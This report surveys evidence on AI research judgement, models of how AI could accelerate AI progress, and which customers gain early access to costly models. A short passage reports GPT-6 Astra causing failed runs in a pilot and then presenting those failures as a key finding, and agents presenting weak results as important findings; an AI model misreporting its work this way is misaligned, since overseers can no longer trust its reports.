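To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and asked an AI to judge how much effort recent entries took. Both methods suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

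According to METR, even if an agent can do better than a person with $1,000, a company that runs it ten times won't get ten times the gain, because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and further runs soon use them up. People make slower progress but can find improvements that agents can't. The Decoder reports that people had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into NanoGPT, so a horizon of $3,000 covers only a tiny part of such a project.

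Jaffe and Sherburn cite this study as evidence that agents are approaching experts' cost-effectiveness. METR itself concludes more modestly that agents working alone haven't had a dramatic effect on NanoGPT.

TasteVal's results are more favourable to AI. Jaffe and Sherburn plot performance against spending for four tasks. On all four, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money, so the plots show no point at which the experts become better value. The results may differ partly because METR tested only older models. The NanoGPT estimate is also rough, because it depends on two interviews and an AI's guesses. But TasteVal stops after 40 hours of chip use, which may be too soon for the experts' advantage to appear.

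### Judgement without a clear score

Choosing a research project is harder to test, because nobody can run every project to see which would have worked best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

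Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and nearly all the models were statistically close to that. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The models' weakness at choosing between proposals could matter for plans to automate safety research.

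TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model whose judgement was better than theirs could get a low score. The experts also often disagreed with each other, and their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and filtering. If experienced researchers can't agree on which proposals are good, companies will also find it hard to identify the researchers with the best taste.

Other tests compare AI predictions with what happened to papers after publication. In late 2025, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rank 38 papers on AI training methods by how quickly they would gain citations. All three did about equally badly. But the test had no human baseline, and citation counts partly reflect fashion and fame.

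Models can learn this kind of judgement from past decisions. In a study of eight social sciences, researchers trained models to predict which of four journal tiers would publish a research idea. The table shows the results for management research.

| | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31% |
| Majority vote of 48 expert gatekeepers | 42% |
| Small model trained on past decisions | 59% |

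The winning model, Qwen3-4B, has only about 4 billion parameters and costs very little to run. The experts in this study had no clear score to work with either, and the model still beat them. It may have learned what journals tend to publish instead of what makes research good, but predicting an editor's decision is still useful. A company with good records of its past projects might get better judgement by training a small model on those records than by paying for a frontier model's longer reasoning.

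### Complete research projects

Some tests give an agent a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

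The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

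AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same problems, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents could therefore get useful criticism cheaply but couldn't use it to improve their research.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the software around the model probably didn't cause them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) reports equally negative early results from another test, InnovationEval.

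Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The October trial covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

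Models did better on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on jobs that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that job.

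Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in a second trial in November. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch AI's general index, so a top score there doesn't mean a model can do this work as well as an employee.

### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

AI does best on tasks where it can check its progress quickly and cheaply, and worst on tasks where somebody has to decide what counts as progress. This difference appears even within individual models.

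| Model | Compute multiplier in TasteVal | Result where judgement matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | Authors rejected both of its papers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | Near chance on TASTE |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | Near chance on TASTE |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | Met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | Met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements |

Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best expert in TasteVal but couldn't produce an acceptable paper in six days. Weak engineering can't explain this failure, because Opus did about as well in TasteVal when it wrote its own code.

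Jaffe and Sherburn also tested more directly how much checking matters. On four of their tasks, they removed the validation data and didn't tell the models how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score. Even so, a clear score may account for about half of the models' measured skill.

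Ease of checking can't fully explain these results. Anyone can time a NanoGPT program in minutes, but people still overtook the agents on larger budgets, apparently because the agents ran out of ideas. The small model that predicted journal decisions had no way to check its answers, but it had learned from thousands of past decisions, so the feedback that mattered came during training. A shortage of such feedback may explain why models are weak at choosing projects, since few companies keep records of good and bad research choices.

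Current evidence suggests that AI can do much of an expert's work on a well-defined research problem at a small fraction of the cost, but can't yet replace the person who chooses the problem and decides whether the answer is worth anything. That person may become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper, which would make returns to human research taste more convex, at least for a while.

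Companies can also have an expert choose the problems and AI search for solutions. None of these tests measured how well that works. TasteVal barred its experts from using AI to design experiments, and METR compared people with agents working alone. METR expects a good combination of people and AI to beat either alone, but notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI help than without it. It thinks a controlled comparison would be very informative but difficult to organise.

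## How much better research judgement speeds up AI progress

AI companies improve their models mostly by experiment. A researcher thinks of a change to the training data or method, tests it on a small model, and tries it on larger ones if it works. Companies have more ideas than they have chips to test, so progress depends on how many experiments they can run and how much they learn from each one. Research taste mainly affects how much they learn.

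The AI Futures model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, forecasts how AI will speed up its own development. In simplified form, it treats research output as:

*T* × [*α*·*C*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)·*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *T* is research taste, *C* is experimental compute and *L* is the labour that writes and runs the experiments. The weight *α* sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and *ρ* sets how well one can replace the other. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *ρ*). Extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits output when σ is below 1.

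The table shows how much output rises if a company adds labour but no chips, with compute and labour weighted equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 298 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 30 times | No limit |
| 0.87 (the AI Futures model's central estimate) | 2.9 times | 13 times | 88 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
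| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Taste multiplies everything else in the formula, so doubling it doubles output in every row, including the last. The AI Futures model also assumes diminishing returns to experimental compute, so ten times the compute is worth only about 4.5 times as much. If compute were the only limit, doubling taste would therefore raise output as much as having 2.9 times the chips.

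Compute can also make up for poor taste, an effect the formula leaves out. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) that running many large experiments lets researchers "paper over" a flawed implementation or badly chosen settings. A company with plenty of chips can tolerate more bad guesses, so taste should be most valuable where chips are scarcest.

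### How far apart are median and top researchers?

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, put the gap between a median and a top AI researcher at about threefold. Its forecasters also surveyed researchers at AI companies, who estimated that replacing a company's actual staff with top researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2.5, and that replacing a hypothetical staff of median researchers would speed it up by a factor of 6.25. The first figure is smaller because real companies already employ some of the best people.

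The AI Futures model assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed and that a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Each standard deviation then multiplies taste by about 1.5, and a one-in-a-hundred researcher has 2.7 times the median. These differences are far smaller than the differences in pay between star researchers and their colleagues, as we would expect from the superstar effect.

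The model's creators surveyed 12 people to check the shape of this curve. The respondents thought that moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds about as much taste per standard deviation as moving from the median to the top. If they are right, taste rises by a constant percentage with each standard deviation, with no extra jump for the very best.

This evidence is very weak. Twelve people gave their impressions of a quality that nobody had measured, and one of the model's creators advised taking the results with a "huge grain of salt". TasteVal has since measured part of taste on small tasks, but it didn't compare median researchers with top ones. The curve is even less certain beyond the human range. If the pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times that researcher's taste, but the reader who raised this example had no idea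 whether it would continue.

The same reader questioned how the model combines researchers. It averages the taste of all the researchers at a company, so a few stars barely change the result. In a real company, those stars may set everyone else's direction, which would make them worth far more than their share of the average.

### Converting quality into quantity

Many models of AI research automation use the number of researchers as an input, so their builders need a way to account for better researchers. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth at the research group Forethought, does this by asking how many more average researchers would speed up progress as much as making every researcher slightly better. In his illustration, raising every researcher's ability by one standard deviation or tripling the number of researchers would each make progress 1.5 times as fast.

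Tripling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by only 1.5, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for each other. If this relationship holds at every scale, the pace rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.37 (log 1.5 / log 3). A 900-fold rise in labour, which is about 6.2 triplings, would then multiply the pace by about 12 (1.5^6.2) before any further bottleneck.

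The same conversion, run in reverse, equates a genius who could speed up a field tenfold with about 500 average researchers. Davidson accepts that no number of average people could replace such a person. His model unrealistically assumes that quality can be turned into headcount and that extra headcount never stops helping, and he hopes these two assumptions roughly cancel out. The result depends on each further standard deviation of ability bringing the same 1.5-fold gain.

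Davidson later found a reason to think he had overestimated the effect of researcher quality. His central assumptions implied that ten times the effective training compute (which counts better algorithms as extra compute) would improve AI researchers enough to make progress four times as fast. When he recalculated the speedup from the *AI 2027* survey and an estimate by Greenblatt, he got only 2.2 times.

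With the lower figure, a company would currently gain more from running twice as many copies of its model than from doubling the effective compute used to train it. This seemed wrong to Davidson, but nobody knows the figure well. Companies should favour better models if it is near 4 and more copies if it is near 2.

### How much does a shortage of chips slow things down?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times the labour. The copies had the same skills as the staff they replaced and their own chips to run on, but compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate.

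| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed with the copies | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Four of the five researchers expected less than the 12-fold gain from Davidson's conversion. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to take less than four months, with a slowdown afterwards.

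The comparison with Davidson's figure is rough. One person thinking 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so the scenario should be worth more than 900 ordinary copies. The five researchers also came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

They also disagreed about how far better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project. Two said 10% to 15%, while two others said at least twofold and perhaps four- or fivefold. One argued that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as possible, because noisy results limit what anyone can learn. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, so a lot of careful thought might identify more of the few that matter most.

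Economists have tried to estimate σ from company spending. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the same method. When they measured compute in the ordinary way, σ was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for chips. When they counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

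Both results come from the falling share of spending that goes to wages. Compute has become cheaper relative to researchers, so the falling wage share suggests that companies have been replacing people with chips. But models have grown so quickly that a single frontier-sized experiment has become more expensive relative to researchers. On that measure, companies have had to spend a growing share of their money on experiments because researchers couldn't substitute for experiments.

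The answer therefore depends on whether researchers have to test ideas on models near the size of the best ones. Some methods work only on large models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training a model on human feedback might not help GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3. If small experiments are usually enough, cheap AI labour could achieve a great deal, because most of the time people spend on small experiments goes into writing the code.

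Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson avoided the problem in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) by setting σ to 1, a middle value, and then tested how much this assumption mattered. They noted that if compute were a worse substitute for scientists, it would make sense to invest more in scientists.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive and suggests giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But with equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers raises output by 47% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Few managers could estimate their output that precisely, so it would be better to ask about a tenfold increase.

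### When extra researchers find the same ideas

Chips aren't the only reason more labour may achieve little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent can reach only the lower part but picks faster for the money. The share of apples left on the tree is:

*λ*·e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*)·e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

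The first term covers the apples within the agent's reach, and the second covers those above it. *λ* is the share the agent can reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are spending on humans and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. More spending on agents shrinks only the first term, so a second agent mostly looks for apples the first has already picked.

We can also use the model to compare a cheap agent with an expensive one. Suppose the cheap agent can reach half the apples and picks them ten times as fast per dollar as a person. The expensive agent can reach 80% but costs three times as much to run as the cheap one. The table shows the share of apples that each agent would pick alone, if $1 million of human work would pick 63%.

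| Budget | Cheap agent | Expensive agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| $260,000 | 46% | 46% | 23% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 65% | 39% |
| $1 million | 50% | 77% | 63% |

The cheap agent is the better buy up to about $260,000 of spending. After that it finds almost nothing more, and even people overtake it at about $690,000. A company that could use only the cheap agent and people should spend the first $220,000 on the agent and everything after that on people.

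Records from the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this. One of the best human contributions was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used it in much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each by applying standard programming tricks. Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that in March 2026 an agent could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on an optimisation problem before getting stuck.

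Shallow improvements can still be valuable if they apply widely enough. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Small gains can also add up. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days on a small training program. It tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and made training roughly 11% faster.

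Separate evidence suggests that AI agents tend to look for ideas in the same places. Researchers used six language models to generate 37,802 research ideas and found that the ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature the models had started from.

Cunningham and Shetty expect each new model to bring a burst of progress, then a return to the usual human pace. In practice, frequent releases would blur these bursts together, and human discoveries would open up new work for agents. They also leave out the help AI gives people, and assume that searching for improvements takes only thought, although AI research also needs chips. Progress could keep accelerating on its own if each generation of agents finds enough improvements to let the next find ones that were previously out of reach. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond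 what current agents can find.

### Breadth matters more than brilliance

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the return to intelligence in any field of research. He divides research into many tasks and combines their outputs as follows:

rate of progress ∝ [∫ *r*(*j*)^*θ* d*j*]^(1/*θ*)

The output of task *j* is *r*(*j*), and *θ* sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If *θ* were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and improving one task could raise the total without limit. At −1, it is a harmonic mean, which depends most on the tasks with the lowest output. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2.

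Estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields put the median *θ* at about −1, equivalent to a σ of 0.5. These estimates come from differences between human team members, so they may not apply to machines. But Jones points out that computers already do some research calculations in a minute that would take a person a lifetime, and his own subject, economics, hasn't sped up to match.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If *θ* is −1 and every machine already in use became infinitely good at its present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of those tasks, and microscopes, buildings and the like did the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Each further increase in intelligence adds less than the one before, because the tasks it doesn't improve take up a growing share of the budget.

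Taking over more human tasks has the opposite effect. The table gives the upper limit on progress if AI is infinitely good at everything it does.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum pace |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In Jones's model, doing the same tasks better has diminishing returns, while doing more of the tasks has convex returns. An AI that can do most of the work therefore doesn't have to be exceptionally good at it. For a tenfold acceleration, an AI that takes on 60% of human tasks has to become 100 times as productive as today's machines, but one that takes on 80% has to become only 10 times as productive.

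*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI research. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, tasks are complements, so running more copies of an AI can't make up for the tasks that none of them can do.

Choosing experiments could be a bottleneck in AI research. If so, an AI with better research judgement would be valuable for removing it, even if it writes code no faster than a cheap one. The chips that run the experiments would then most likely become the bottleneck. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and modest gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are a large part of it. AI research has features of both.

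### What forecasters expected and what has happened

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both extra compute and better algorithms. The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

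Both groups then considered a world in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, but the specialists' barely changed, to 20.5%. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on day-long tasks, since many participants expected that by 2027 anyway. METR described the survey as a pilot and warned that participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

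Instead of running another survey, METR next sought to measure the effect. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

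By Davidson's conversion, a 1.9-fold acceleration is equivalent to having nearly six times as many researchers. The true acceleration could be much smaller. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

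The estimate covers every kind of AI help, including coding. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions this would make each researcher more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. A large increase in code therefore seems to produce a much smaller increase in research, and faster coding could explain much of the acceleration without any improvement in research judgement.

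It is also unclear whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and Shetty's model suggests that part of the acceleration could fade as agents use up the easy improvements. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

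### When one excellent AI is worth more than many cheap ones

Davidson's figures give a rough test of whether a more expensive AI is worth its price. If *k* cheap copies speed up research by a factor of *k*^0.37, an AI that costs *k* times as much as one copy must speed it up by more than that. At ten times the price, it must make research more than 2.3 times as fast as one cheap copy would, and at 100 times, more than 5.5 times as fast. An AI whose taste was 3.7 times as good, like the one-in-a-thousand researcher's, would be worth up to 35 times the price.

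That test is too strict when experimental compute is short or when the copies keep finding the same ideas, because extra copies then add less than they do in the formula. In the extreme case they add nothing, and any improvement in taste is worth having if it outweighs what the company gives up to get it. The company may mainly be giving up chips. If it moves a tenth of its chips from experiments to running a better model, it loses at most a tenth of its research output. Learning 11% more from each experiment would make up for that, and about 7% more would be enough if returns to compute diminish as they do in the AI Futures model.

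Many cheap AIs are the better choice for writing code, finding bugs and running small experiments, where results come back quickly and easy improvements remain. Using an excellent AI makes most sense for a few decisions about very large experiments, which a company can't afford to repeat. Greenblatt considers these decisions the hardest part of AI research to automate, because an AI gets little practice at them. He thinks AI can already match mediocre researchers fairly well, but that this is "not that helpful" because companies need good ones.

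So an expensive AI is most valuable for choosing what to research, but there is least evidence that it can do this well. Frontier models have done little better than chance at choosing between research proposals, but very well at designing experiments towards a clear goal. For now, that favours paying for the best model to design expensive experiments while people choose their goals.

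## Who outside the AI companies gets the most expensive AI

If the predicted order is right, trading firms, chip designers and security teams should be among the first outside the AI companies to use expensive AI. But a developer may not have enough compute to serve everyone, or it may charge a price only some customers are willing to pay. The developer or a government may also hold a model back because it could help people do harm.

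Only the first two fit the economic prediction, because they favour the buyers who would gain the most. A safety restriction would remain even if chips were free, and customers can't remove it by paying more. So a list of early customers supports the prediction only if safety wasn't the reason they got access first.

### Paying for speed

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a limited preview of Ultrafast, its high-speed service, which runs on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the service ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable public model, at up to 750 output tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

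At full speed, the model can write 50,000 tokens in 67 seconds instead of about 16 minutes. If engineers need those tokens to find the cause of a system failure that costs their company $10,000 a minute, Ultrafast saves about $144,000. It saves nothing if the tokens are for a report due next week. Speed is valuable when an answer loses its value quickly, as it does in trading and during a cyberattack.

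The first customers worked in coding, commerce, financial research, customer support and other interactive services. One was the trading firm Jane Street, where John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants, praised Ultrafast for helping developers work with more focus. Having a trading firm among the first customers fits the prediction that trading comes early, but Crepezzi's comment is evidence only about programming there.

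Jane Street reportedly had exclusive access to Ultrafast, according to Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which the firm sponsors. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a group of customers, unless the exclusive access covered something narrower than Ultrafast as a whole. Patel also said that Jane Street is one of Anthropic's biggest customers and makes far more from the AI than Anthropic does.

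OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says that capacity is limited and that the company will choose applicants by "workload fit and availability", so the first places don't simply go to the highest bidder. On the form, applicants can describe their workload, expected usage, current provider and problems with delays. Their answers would help OpenAI estimate how much speed is worth to each applicant and which applicants it could win from a competitor.

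OpenAI also wanted to learn where speed makes the biggest difference, so it had reason to choose a varied group. The presence of online shops and support teams therefore isn't strong evidence against the predicted order. Willingness to pay matters more now that Ultrafast is on OpenAI's price list, so a breakdown of its sales by industry would be a much better test than the preview.

### Access that money couldn't buy

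Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in critical software. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access.

The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected models with similar skills to soon reach people who might misuse them, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its requirements.

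Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to these partners, according to WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a vendor's guide for business customers. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Businesses outside the programme couldn't buy access at any price, so the partners didn't get it by outbidding them.

Later versions make the reason for the restriction clearer. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an independent guide, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic charges the same for both, so neither price nor a shortage of chips can explain why Mythos is restricted.

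Glasswing is weak evidence for the theory, even though security is one of the high-value uses in the predicted ranking. A model that is very good at finding flaws is valuable to defenders but dangerous in the hands of attackers, so Anthropic's safety policy would have put defenders first even if they had been willing to pay very little.

Governments can also decide who gets access first. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government approved them. OpenAI didn't publish their names or say what kinds of organisation they were, so outsiders can't compare them with the predicted order. The company called the arrangement temporary and said it didn't want government-controlled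 access to become normal.

The same article describes a stricter intervention, in which the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. During the suspension, no customer could use Fable 5, however valuable their use for it.

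OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

The table compares these releases. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Release | First outside users | Price | Main limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Free credits, then $25 and $125 | Safety |
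| GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 organisations | $5 and $30 | Government request |
| Ultrafast preview, GPT-5.6 Sol | Companies that OpenAI chose | Not announced | Short supply |
| Ultrafast, GPT-6.2 Astra | Customers who will pay the premium | $24 and $120 | Willingness to pay |

### Where the spending goes

A small number of customers account for most of Anthropic's revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports figures the company disclosed before going public. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

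The investment research firm Sacra gives a broader breakdown from the same disclosures. About 11,900 customers who spend at least $100,000 a year account for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers for the other 26%. The average large customer therefore spends roughly 9,600 times as much as the average small one. Sacra's figures imply third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. If the top five had their usual share, they spent about $850 million each that quarter.

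This heavy-tailed distribution doesn't show that returns to better AI are convex, because large companies have more staff and more work, so they spend more on almost everything. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous collection of estimates about Anthropic, lists a deployment of 470,000 seats at the consulting firm Deloitte. At only $2 per seat per month, a deployment of that size would cost about $11 million a year, enough to put a company among Anthropic's 250 largest customers even if its staff used AI only for emails.

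Spending per employee would be more informative. The same note estimates that businesses pay about $150 to $250 a month per developer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or $13 for each day a developer uses it. The source is weak, but if the figure is roughly right, typical use costs about 1% of a $250,000 salary. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. He also reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Most large companies evidently aren't yet spending much of their budget on frontier AI, although a few of their teams could be spending heavily.

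Programming appears to be a major source of demand. In a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers, described by AllMind, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of spending on models for coding. Anthropic's prices are high, so its larger share in coding suggests that buyers are more willing to pay for quality there. But Menlo has a financial interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic, and market share doesn't measure how difficult the work was.

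Much of Anthropic's AI is sold through other companies, which makes it hard to tell who finally uses it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue, or about $550 million, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two programming tools that pass customers' requests to AI models. If so, about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year came from two companies whose customers could have been writing anything from a trading system to a school website.

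The table sets the predicted order against what is known about customers outside the AI companies.

| Predicted rank | Use | Observed customers | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI research | Customers who may be copying Claude | They break Anthropic's rules, and their number is unknown |
| 2 | Trading | Jane Street | Its published example concerns programming |
| 3 | Chip design | Nvidia and Broadcom, through Glasswing | They got Mythos Preview for security work |
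| 4 | Security | About 200 Glasswing organisations | Anthropic chose them for safety reasons |
| 5 | Drug discovery | Vetted life scientists | Anthropic restricts their access for safety reasons |
| 6 | Mathematics | No named customer | Buyers may be using ordinary public access |
| 7 | Everyday software | Probably large coding services | High spending may reflect a large amount of work |

The first row comes from an unusual disclosure. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. One set of answers can improve a model that serves millions of people, so a developer could justify spending a lot to get them. Anthropic's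 figure also includes other violations, and it isn't known how much each kind contributed.

Advertising is missing from the ranking but may belong near the top, because it has both the wide reach and the easy checks that the adoption rule favours. Dylan Patel repeated an unconfirmed rumour that Meta once provided as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. He argued that Meta earns far more from AI than it pays for it, by using it to improve its advertising systems and keep people on its apps longer. A tiny improvement can affect billions of people, and Meta can test it on some of them within days.

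### Two large software rewrites

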